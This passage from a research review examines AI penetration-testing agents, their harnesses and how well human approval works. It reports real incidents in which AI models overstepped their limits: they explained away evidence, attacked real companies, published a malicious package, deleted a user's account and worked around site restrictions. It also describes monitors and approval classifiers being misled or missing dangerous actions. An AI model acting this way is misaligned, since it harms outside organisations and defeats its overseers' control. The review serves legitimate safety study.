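| Plain agent with a shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool interfaces and reference material | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty scores and tree search as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
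| With an external record as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools helped most on the short tasks and made no difference on the company network, where planning and the external record each added one machine out of five. This fits the analysis of failures well, though the effect is small. With Claude Opus 4.5, the full system completed 91% of the XBOW tasks in its best trial, compared with 61% for the best older system. The full system also solved 10 of 13 new machines in a live competition in 2025. Those machines had no public solutions, so the system could not have relied on memorised answers.

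The study measured how long agents stayed on one path, but did not count repeated commands. The original PentestGPT went 12.4 steps deep on average before changing direction, compared with 5.1 for the new version. On a machine called Falafel, the original made 47 failed attempts to crack a password. The new version gave up on cracking, looked for other ways to log in, and found a flaw in how the website compared passwords. The planning therefore probably reduced repetition, at least of strategies.

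The limit on failed attempts also made the agent give up on a problem it might have solved, because the limit applies whether an attack is hopeless or just needs a new idea. A machine called PlayerTwo used a custom protocol with no public documentation. Deng and colleagues report that the agent correctly identified the service but abandoned that branch, which was the way in, after failing three times to find a flaw.

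### What do stronger models change?

Stronger models complete more tasks, even in old harnesses. The original PentestGPT completed 27% of the XBOW tasks with GPT-4o, 42% with GPT-5 and 53% with GPT-5.2 using extended reasoning. But on the company network, it took over at most one of the five machines with each of these models.

The harness hardly matters if the model is below some level of ability. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes a system that tries to correct its own failed commands, and reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama3-7B consistently failed to exploit anything with it. A better model, on the other hand, can make a remedy unnecessary. Lovelace and colleagues report that a retrieval failure that some additions are meant to fix never occurred in their autonomous trials.

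The strongest evidence about general coding agents comes from *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, a technical report from Northwestern University by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026). They tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was not modified for security work. On 120 vulnerable practice systems, Claude Code did better at almost every stage than Codex, Gemini Code Assist and three specialised systems, including PentestGPT.

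Claude Code also stopped stalled commands and tried something else, while Codex and Gemini Code Assist sometimes waited on the same command for a long time. When the researchers replaced either the model or the harness, the agent never got as far as confirming an exploitable weakness. Yu and colleagues also found that the pairing of model and harness mattered when they moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1.

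Even so, Claude Code repeated work. In one test, its Nmap scan failed because the command lacked administrator rights on the tester's own machine. Adding `sudo` would have fixed this, but Claude Code switched to other tools. It scanned the first 100 ports, then the first 1,000, then a list of common ports, and finally a wider range, where it found the vulnerable service. These scans mostly repeated the same work, but an exact-match detector would not have flagged them because the commands all differed. The whole attack took 26 steps.

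Wang and colleagues then added an external planner and called the result CheckMate. The planner stores every available action with the facts it requires and the facts it may produce. For example, the agent must have found a program before it can search for exploits for it. On each turn, the planner lists the actions whose requirements are met, and the model picks one. A coding agent carries it out, and a model translates the output into new facts. Because the planner tracks completed actions, the model should not choose them again.

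CheckMate solved the same test in three steps. Across 20 tasks that both systems could complete, it cost 53% less than Claude Code alone and took 54% less time. In three runs of each task, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on 25% of the tasks. Asking Claude Code to maintain a structured plan in a file lowered its median cost from $1.43 to $1.11, still above CheckMate's $0.56. Wang and colleagues did not count repeats across these tasks, so the evidence that planning reduced them comes from the detailed example and the savings.

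Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer models may need less help with planning. A broader comparison in June 2026 tested 19 models with the same general-purpose harness on 300 target servers, according to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026). Each server ran one vulnerable service alongside one or three secure ones, and the agent did not know which service was vulnerable. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, and models that were more capable in general tended to do better.

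Because the harness was held constant, this is good evidence that the model strongly affects whether an agent completes attacks. The success rates do not measure how agents behaved when they failed. An agent that spent 50 turns attacking a secure service would count the same as one that gave up after two. The secure services would be a good test of persistence, because any long series of attacks on them is wasted effort.

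### Would less repetition mean less harm?

Reducing repetition might also limit damage, since an agent that sends fewer commands has fewer chances to cause it. In the 26-step test, Claude Code also tried default passwords and uploaded a web shell (a page that lets an attacker run commands on the server), while CheckMate did neither.

The number of commands is a poor measure of harm. CheckMate took three steps, the last of which ran an exploit that gave it root access. If the owner had put the server off limits, all three steps would have been out of scope, and no loop detector or efficiency measure would have detected the violation.

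Some remedies could increase the risk. If a detector stops an agent from repeating a harmless scan, the agent may instead try a dangerous exploit or target another company's machine. PentestGPT v2 explored an average of 7.8 branches per machine, compared with 3.2 for the original. This is an improvement on a practice machine, but on a live network it means trying a wider range of attacks on systems that people are using. The security professionals who reviewed AutoPentester's results for Ginige and colleagues liked its automation but warned that automated exploitation needs careful handling in production.

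A loop detector might halve the number of commands an agent sends without stopping it from scanning the payroll server. To find out whether a remedy reduces harm, researchers would have to run the same agent with and without the remedy and label each command by its target and effect.

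## What harm can unchecked commands do?

Repeated commands can lock accounts, overload servers and fill disks, even when each command is harmless on its own. But the most serious incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 had other causes. In most of them, an agent attacked a real company because it mistook the company's systems for part of an exercise.

### Which commands can safely run twice?

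Programmers call a command idempotent if running it twice leaves the system in the same state as running it once. Printing the current account's name is idempotent because it changes nothing. Setting a file's permissions to a fixed value is idempotent too, since the second run leaves them unchanged.

| Command | What a second run does |
|---|---|
| Print the current account's name | Nothing new |
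| Set a file's permissions to a fixed value | Nothing new |
| Delete a named file | Fails, because the file has gone |
| Add a line to a settings file | Leaves a duplicate, which may stop a program from starting |
| Submit a form | Creates a second record |
| Try a wrong password | Adds another failure to the account's count |
| Run an exploit that corrupts a program's memory | May crash a program that survived the first attempt |

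Idempotent commands can still do harm. Deleting a file is idempotent, but the file is lost the first time the command runs. A search that changes no data can slow a server for everyone else. The text of a command is also not a reliable sign of its effects, because a request that appears only to fetch a web page may restart a device or place an order.

### How an agent locks an account

Many organisations lock an account after a set number of failed logins, to stop attackers from guessing passwords. Suppose the limit is five and an agent tries each wrong password three times. The second try of the second password is the fifth failure, so the account locks.

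If an account locks after *L* failed logins and an agent tries each password *r* times, the account locks on password number *L*/*r*, rounded up. Here *L* is 5 and *r* is 3, so it locks on the second password. An agent that tried each password once could have tested four without locking the account.

If the agent tries the same list of passwords on 200 employees' accounts, it can lock all 200 employees out until the locks expire or an administrator lifts them. The locks also make the test less reliable, because a locked account usually rejects even the correct password, sometimes with the same message as for a wrong one. If an account locks before the agent reaches the correct password, the agent could record that password as wrong and miss a real weakness.

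A loop detector may not prevent an account lockout if the agent tries one wrong password on three different services. If all three check the same company directory, the directory may count three failures. Some login systems ignore repeats of the same wrong password, which would prevent the lockout in this example, but an agent can't assume that its target does this.

### Overloaded servers, full disks and lost time

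Retrying after a timeout can overload a server, because the server may keep working on a request after the agent has stopped waiting for it. Suppose a database search takes 60 seconds, the harness times out after ten, and the agent immediately retries each time. Within a minute the server is running six copies of the search. Each copy slows the others, so the searches take longer and more of them run at once.

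Agents can produce heavy traffic. Willison (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that OpenAI's agents had sent "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to one of the foundation's services. It is unclear from this figure how many queries were repeats.

Repeating a command can fill a disk if each attempt leaves files behind. If an agent tries ten times to copy a 2 GB database and loses the connection near the end each time, it may leave almost 20 GB of useless files. A database on a full disk can't save new records, and the server may stop keeping logs. A single command can also fill a disk, as PenTest2.0's suggestion to compress an entire filesystem might have done.

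Repeating a command wastes testing time even when it does no other harm. If the owner allows testing only between midnight and 6 a.m., and a 40-minute scan runs four times, the three extra scans use up two of the six hours. The agent may then never test some of the machines, and the owner could mistake the absence of findings for a sign that they are secure.

These examples show how harm can arise, but no study seems to have counted how often repeated commands cause lockouts or outages in live tests.

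### Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests

The evidence is much better for agents that attacked the wrong system. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular, an outside testing company, had built.

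According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access without either company knowing. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products, as is normal in such tests. The four cases involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, expecting the exercise's fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems, all of which probably belonged to security companies that scan new packages, installed it. One company's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

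The model had seen plenty of evidence that the repository was real. It wrote that the registration process "smells like the REAL internet", and in its next action it reasoned that publishing there would be unacceptable if this was the real internet. But it then decided that the internet was probably simulated. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

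Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly described evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The model's false belief that the target wasn't real does not fully explain what it did. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. When told outright that the host was on the public internet, the model did not use its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

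Anthropic also tried inserting a reminder to stay within the scope of the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, in 55% when one turn had passed since the reminder, and in 40% when three had. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These results are more direct evidence that instructions become less effective than the attention measurements of Wan and colleagues are, because they record the model's behavior. The decline took only three turns, so it did not require a long context.

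After failing to solve its exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It identified the company as real but mistakenly treated it as part of the exercise, because the names matched and the website was reachable. In the most aggressive of its four runs, the model downloaded user records and deleted a user's account.

Opus 4.7 acted against the target about as often with further proof that the company was real (67% of replays) as without it (69%). A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those replays involved only reading data. A message from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. The model had evidently not checked whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked it who had authorised the attack, every response acknowledged that nobody had.

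The third case involved an unreleased research model. The exercise automatically shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while searching for it. The model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It then broke into a nearby system, which it took for another contestant's target, but stopped after recognising a real company's name.

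The model may have backed off by luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Allowing it to end a broken exercise without penalty might have prevented the intrusion. When new instructions allowed this, the model always abandoned the task within four turns of losing its target.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did try to stop after it accidentally made its target unreachable and realised that the task was now impossible. Its abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. Of the four cases, only this one clearly involves repetition, and the model was right to keep trying to stop.

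In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could harm somebody). It found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide their actions.

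Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This offers little reassurance about penetration testing, because testers instruct the model to attack systems.

In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rate was lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

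### Intrusions by Meta's and Google's models

The same fault at Irregular also affected Meta. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access, and called this "the exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed. The news site The Information reported that the model had also made changes inside the company's system. These facts do not show how the model reasoned about its target, so attributing the case to biased reasoning or any other cause would be a guess.

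A Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May 2026, also during an Irregular test, according to a news report that Willison quotes. In one case it guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google said the model ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real.

The Gemini model changed its assessment only after it had gained access. Guessing a series of different passwords can lock an account as effectively as repeating the same command, although it does not count as a repeated command.

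### Real forms and blocked pages

An agent can also cause trouble by persisting after it has been blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its page-fetching tool.

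Anthropic called the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the four intrusions. It described most of these cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

When these agents met an obstacle, they changed their approach and got further. Developers hope for the same behavior when a loop detector blocks a command and prompts the agent for a new one.

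The best-known of these cases fits the description less well. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site and submitted a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers. The model seems to have been under no restriction against submitting forms, so the fault lay partly in the task, which allowed it to act on real forms.

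In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before the final step. This may be the incident described in a New York Times report that Willison quotes. According to the report, Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them. Each submission gave the department another record to deal with, whether or not the later ones were retries.

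*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after these findings.

### What would have stopped each case?

Anthropic believes its four intrusions would not have happened if Irregular's exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. The other entries in this table are inferences from the published accounts.

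| Case | Main fault of the model | Correct configuration | Network block | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Explained away evidence and took the risk anyway | Yes | Yes, at first contact with the internet | Perhaps, before it published the package |
| Opus 4.7 | Assumed it had permission | Yes | Yes, at first contact with the real company | Probably, at the same point |
| Research model | Revised a false belief too late | Yes | Yes, if it covered the target machines | Perhaps, before it scanned nearby systems |
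| Early Opus 4.6 | Took an outside machine for part of the exercise | Yes | Yes, if it covered the target machines | Probably, when it first tried to abort |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Unknown | Yes | Probably | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini | Revised a false belief too late | Probably | Probably | Perhaps, before the first login attempt |
| Claude on real websites | Mostly worked around restrictions | Not where the task needed the web | Only in part | Probably, before it submitted a form |

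Isolation takes effect before the other controls and does not depend on the model's assumptions. But it is also the control that failed, so it needs a second control as a backup.

A network block could fill that role, but it would have to cover the target machines' own connections. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 reached the internet through machines inside the exercise. A harness that checked only the address in each command might have let those commands through, because they went to an authorised machine that passed the traffic on. A block would do less for an agent that needs the web, since a rule that lets the agent read a site would also let it submit a false report there.

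How well human approval works depends on what the approver knows. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the exercises were online, so a person approving Mythos 5's commands would have shared the model's false premise. In the Opus 4.7 case, an approver might have had doubts on seeing an unfamiliar company name. But publishing a package to what looked like a simulated repository might well have seemed a clever solution.

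Reading the model's explanation could have made matters worse. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that reviews records of a model's actions afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the records included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when they did not. The reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as simulated. A person might be harder to mislead, but PenTest2.0 also displayed the model's reason beside every command awaiting human approval.

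Checking each action automatically gave mixed results. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier can deny an action before it runs. It would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 case, 55% in the Opus 4.7 case and 7% in the research model's case. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally dropped the real target after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic thinks the classifier would have stopped both, but would not have reliably stopped the research model, whose actions looked like a normal exercise.

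Stricter classifiers, which Anthropic uses to prevent cyberattacks by its customers, would have blocked all three cases almost at once. But they react to the instruction to attack something, so they would probably block an authorised penetration test too.

### Why no incident rate follows

Two of the investigations published the number of runs they examined, and their rates are very different. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found intrusions in six, or about one in 23,500. According to the report that Willison quotes, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two exercises, or about one for every six attempts.

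The figures differ mostly because the two investigations counted different things. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. Many of the runs in Anthropic's review may never have had a working connection. The institute also counted actions rather than runs, and its 19 included failed attempts. Neither figure comes from a penetration test for a client.

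Anthropic's own count also changed because its first search missed a set of runs, so the January case involving Opus 4.6 was not found until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as severe. That is reassuring, although the review relied on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by another. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

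Other companies have disclosed less. According to Willison, Google learned of its three cases in July but did not disclose them until a reporter asked in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* mentions researchers who said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites.

Victims may not notice intrusions that the developers miss. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed theirs. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...* that Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to notice and by their lack of real-time monitoring.

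The public record therefore probably omits some incidents, and it omits nearly all the uneventful runs needed to calculate an incident rate. Commercial penetration tests are even harder to count because their results are normally confidential. An agent could scan the wrong company's server during a paid test without anyone outside the contract hearing of it.

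## Does human approval catch the agent's mistakes?

Human approval stops a dangerous command only if the reviewer recognises the danger, and people often don't. In the most direct test, 86% of paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. In a controlled study of penetration testing, people supervising an agent went out of scope far more often than people working without one. Neither study tested approval at its best, with a careful professional reading every command before it reaches a client's network.

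### The argument for approval

The case for asking a person rests on four premises:

1. Agents sometimes ignore instructions.
2. Some of the commands they propose would do lasting harm.
3. A person who sees such a command before it runs will recognise it and refuse it.
4. Asking costs less than the harm it prevents.

Good evidence shows that agents ignore instructions, and some of what they do is hard to undo, as when Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real user's account. How much approval requests burden the person depends on how often the harness sends them. The claim that a person will recognise a bad command deserves more attention than it gets, because the person has to read the request, work out what the command will do, know whether the owner has authorised it, and be willing to interrupt the work.

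Suppose the owner has authorised testing of the addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.127, and the agent proposes `nmap -sV 192.0.2.0/24`. The `/24` covers all 256 addresses up to 192.0.2.255, so half of the scan is out of scope. A tired reviewer would probably miss this, and an alert one might too, because the command looks like a routine scan of the right network.

### Approving is not the same as helping

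PenTest2.0's agent got stuck in a loop even though a person approved every command. Each repeated command tried to gain root access, which was the purpose of the test, so a reviewer looking for danger had no reason to refuse it. The human hint also gave the model a way to prove that it had root access, which a refusal would not have done.

*AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in a system that used GPT-4o to attack three practice machines in June 2024. By default, its harness displayed each shell command and waited for a yes or no. After a "no", the agent was told only that the user had declined. Henke reports that the reviewer "very rarely" refused a command, and suggests that a future version might do without approval.

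Refusals may have been rare because the agent seldom proposed anything dangerous, which would make human approval unnecessary, or because the reviewer had stopped looking, in which case a dangerous command would have been approved too. Henke's rules for refusing make the first explanation more plausible. The reviewer was to refuse only commands that were aimed at the wrong system or likely to overwhelm a server, and had to approve useless ones to avoid nudging the agent towards the known solution. Deciding between the explanations would require knowing how many of the proposed commands met the criteria for refusal, but Henke gives neither that number nor the number of refusals.

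The same rules explain why approval did nothing to stop repetition. Agents carrying out individual tasks sometimes kept retrying without reporting back to the planner. Henke spent $96.20 on ten runs, and $41.10 of that went to a single run, mainly because an agent repeated commands that had failed, presumably with someone's approval each time.

Guidance from a person can help a great deal. In *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o attempt 33 tasks alone and then with a person's help, and the success rate rose from 21% to 64%. On the 11 tasks built around real published vulnerabilities, the number of successes rose from one to eight. The person set one subtask at a time, read the agent's report and chose the next. In one example, the person told the agent that it had misused a program and was not yet root, and that it should correct the mistake.

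The person may not account for all of the improvement, because the harness also cleared the agent's working memory after each subtask, and clearing old exchanges has helped other agents. Even with help, the agent still repeated itself. In one task, it kept trying a database attack that suited a different kind of statement. GPT-4o is also long out of date, and these results are not evidence for approval gates, because the person's role was to choose the subtasks.

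### Forty testers on one network

The best evidence about people supervising agents in penetration tests comes from *Beyond Automation*, in which Yu and colleagues combined a survey with an experiment. The survey's 167 respondents had a median of three years' hands-on experience. Of the 159 who used language models in their tests, 87% said the tools still needed some human intervention.

Even if a system could carry out the whole technical process alone, 85% of respondents would still keep a person involved. The most common reason, given by about two-thirds of that group, was to control risk and keep the test within safe limits.

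Among the 60 users who mostly gave the model a goal and let it work, 43% named departures from scope or safety limits as one of their two most frequent problems. Only one of the 18 who mostly asked it for occasional help did. One respondent attributed these departures partly to the compression of long contexts, but added that the model may not follow the limits consistently even when they remain in the context.

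Yu and colleagues recruited 40 testers, paired them by experience, and randomly assigned one tester in each pair to work with a model and the other to work without one. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a practice network, knowing only its entry address and the authorised scope. The assisted testers used Claude Code running a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The researchers also let the same agent attack the network once by itself.

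Experts scored each confirmed finding from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a machine. A tester could reach "internal" machines only by first breaking into the network's outer zone.

| | 20 testers with the model | 20 testers without it | The agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Broke into an internal machine | 13 | 3 | No |
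| Went out of scope | 15 | 2 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions in total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The model made testers more productive. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the assisted tester scored higher and had more findings, although a tester working without the model had the best individual score, 158. The unsupervised agent kept working on one web application and never got past the outer zone. When one assisted tester's agent stalled on the same application, the tester sent it back to another one, and it then got further into the network.

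But three-quarters of the assisted testers went out of scope, compared with a tenth of the unassisted testers. The p-value that Yu and colleagues report (p = 0.00098) corresponds to 14 pairs in which only the assisted tester went out of scope and one in which only the unassisted tester did. The action totals are less representative, because four people accounted for 87% of the 505 actions. When the researchers excluded those four and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 assisted testers had still gone out of scope.

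The figure of 505 understates the number of machines affected, because scanning a whole block of unauthorised addresses counted as one action. Some of the increase reflects greater opportunity, since assisted testers got into the internal network more often and an agent can send commands faster than a person can type. But opportunity probably doesn't explain all of it, because the assisted testers produced 2.7 times as many findings as the others and 63 times as many out-of-scope actions.

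Assisted testers averaged about 25 out-of-scope actions each, far more than the 0.4 for people working without the model, but about a third of the 73 the agent took when working alone. Sixteen of the 20 assisted testers took fewer than 73. The lower count under supervision is the study's best sign that people restrained the agent, but the study included only one unsupervised run, and another might have produced 10 such actions or 200.

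The study has other serious limits. It covers one network, one model and one eight-hour session. Yu and colleagues chose the model partly because it would carry out authorised tests without frequent safety interruptions, so a more cautious model might have strayed less. The testers knew they were attacking an isolated practice network, and some of them might take more care with a client's network. About 96% of the survey responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, where the law and the available models differ from those elsewhere.

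### When do testers restrain an agent?

Yu and colleagues identified 1,131 interventions by assisted testers, about seven per tester per hour. Individual testers intervened between 8 and 182 times. Testers steered the agent in 544 of these interventions, set a limit or stopped something in 243, and approved a proposal or let work continue in 193.

That is one recorded approval per tester every 50 minutes, so the experiment did not test requiring approval for every command. Most commands may have run without a request, or testers may have clicked through many routine requests that the researchers left out because they counted only substantive interventions. Either way, the results are about general supervision by a person who has handed over the whole task.

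After an approval, the agent continued with the same line of attack in 83.9% of cases. After a tester steered it or set a limit, it switched to another line of attack or added one in about 45% of cases. This difference is expected, since approving a proposal usually means letting the agent carry on. It also shows why approval is a weak remedy for a stuck agent, because a tester can approve every step of a hopeless attack without having to consider whether the attack is worth pursuing.

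When the agent had stopped and was waiting for a reply, only 6.7% of the testers' interventions set a limit or halted something, compared with 39.1% when testers spoke up without being asked. By these figures, about 202 of the 243 restrictions, or five in six, came from testers who were watching the agent and chose to step in.

An approval gate relies on the opposite order, in which the harness stops first and the person then reacts. The agent may have paused mostly at the wrong moments, when no limit was needed, for example to ask which target to attack next. Or a question from the agent may lead people to think about how to proceed rather than whether to proceed. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

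Testers who intervened more often also scored higher (rank correlation 0.70). Intervening may not have raised their scores, because a run that is going well gives a tester more to respond to. The correlation is also not evidence that the more active testers stayed in scope.

### A choice that the agent took for permission

Approval can even cause an out-of-scope action. In one run, the agent offered the tester several options, including testing a network outside the authorised scope. The tester chose that option, and the agent treated the choice as authorisation and began testing. It later recognised that the network was not in the original scope, but continued because the tester had approved it.

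The tester had no authority to widen the scope, but the agent's request to do so looked like a question about tactics. The tester may have assumed that the agent would offer only permitted options, while the agent treated the approval as confirmation that the tester had checked the scope, so neither enforced the limit.

An approval can also affect later commands, because the person's reply stays in the context and can influence what the model proposes. Software that judges actions on a person's behalf can also treat an approval as covering more than the person agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of the classifier that decides whether Claude Code's actions may run. The classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified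 the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user might have approved one similar action earlier, or asked the agent to "clean up" some work without mentioning the destructive step it then took.

Explicit refusals worked better in Yu and colleagues' study, at least for the targets that the tester named. One tester prohibited attacks on several out-of-scope machines that the agent had found, and the agent did not attack them. In another run, the agent refused to test networks outside the written scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run. A third tester asked the agent to check its connection to two authorised internal networks. The agent found another network along the way and tested that too without asking, so a person reviewing its proposals would have had nothing to refuse.

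### Do people read what they approve?

Most of the evidence on human approval comes from programming. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of the tool's permission requests, and it gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of commands, only slightly fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without looking. OpenAI tested an automated reviewer on requests that its own staff had approved while using Codex, and it accepted 99.1% of them. Boredom can't explain the software's approvals, so this suggests that nearly all such requests are routine, unless the software misses the same dangers as the users.

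To test whether people pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic had a research company run a study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

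People caught only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main cause of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the planted commands even early in a session.

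Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default in its product, so it had an interest in manual review doing badly. The testers also had little at stake, since they were not working on their own projects. A penetration tester who is responsible to a client has more reason to read carefully. However, a destructive command should be easier to spot in ordinary programming than in a penetration test, where almost every command is an attack and the reviewer has to pick out the unauthorised ones.

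Developers' accounts also suggest that many approve agents' actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords and other secrets. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

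Being careful in one part of the job therefore doesn't seem to make people careful about approvals. If the same is true in security, a tester who checks every finding before reporting it may still approve the commands that produced it without checking them.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so it can't show how many harmful commands they approved. Approving an action without close review also matters little when the action is harmless,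 such as a simple file search.

### Fatigue, trust and missing information

In psychology, "automation complacency" is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works, and "automation bias" is the tendency to accept its suggestions despite evidence against them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites the classic review of both, by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in its discussion of approval for agents. Summarizing earlier research, Wu and colleagues note that people pay less attention to a warning each time it is repeated and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Both findings apply to a tester who leaves an agent running while writing a report.

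*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. Its thought experiment compares two harnesses for the same agent, one that asks about five actions and one that asks about hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer approves out of habit and misses the one malicious action, which a reviewer with five requests would have read. The reasoning is plausible, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment points in the same direction, but the thought experiment assumes that the reviewer with five requests reads them.

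An experiment with people outside the software industry gives some reason to doubt that human approval catches an agent's mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones (96 of 238).

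Other participants received fewer requests but did not judge them more strictly. One group saw only the ten actions a model had flagged for review, and approved 46% of the excessive ones. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, received about 11 requests each, and approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The 67% figure is higher partly because of a selection effect, as the count for each kind of action excluded participants who had set a rule of "never" for it. The test was also too short to cause much fatigue. Participants who decided on all 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action.

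Still, people refused about 60% of the bad requests in Yan's study, compared with 14% in Anthropic's experiment. The two studies differ in many ways, so any explanation is a guess. One possible reason is that bad requests were more common in Yan's study (seven in 18) than in Anthropic's (one among dozens), and people tend to overlook what they rarely see. Another is that Yan's requests described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money involved. Participants were much better at refusing actions with obvious consequences than ones that looked helpful. For example, 21% approved announcing publicly that the user was away, while 88% approved phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

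The phone call is closer to the problem in penetration testing. Participants may have approved it because they would have welcomed the call, even though nobody had asked for it. A tester might approve an attack on a promising server just outside the scope for the same reason.

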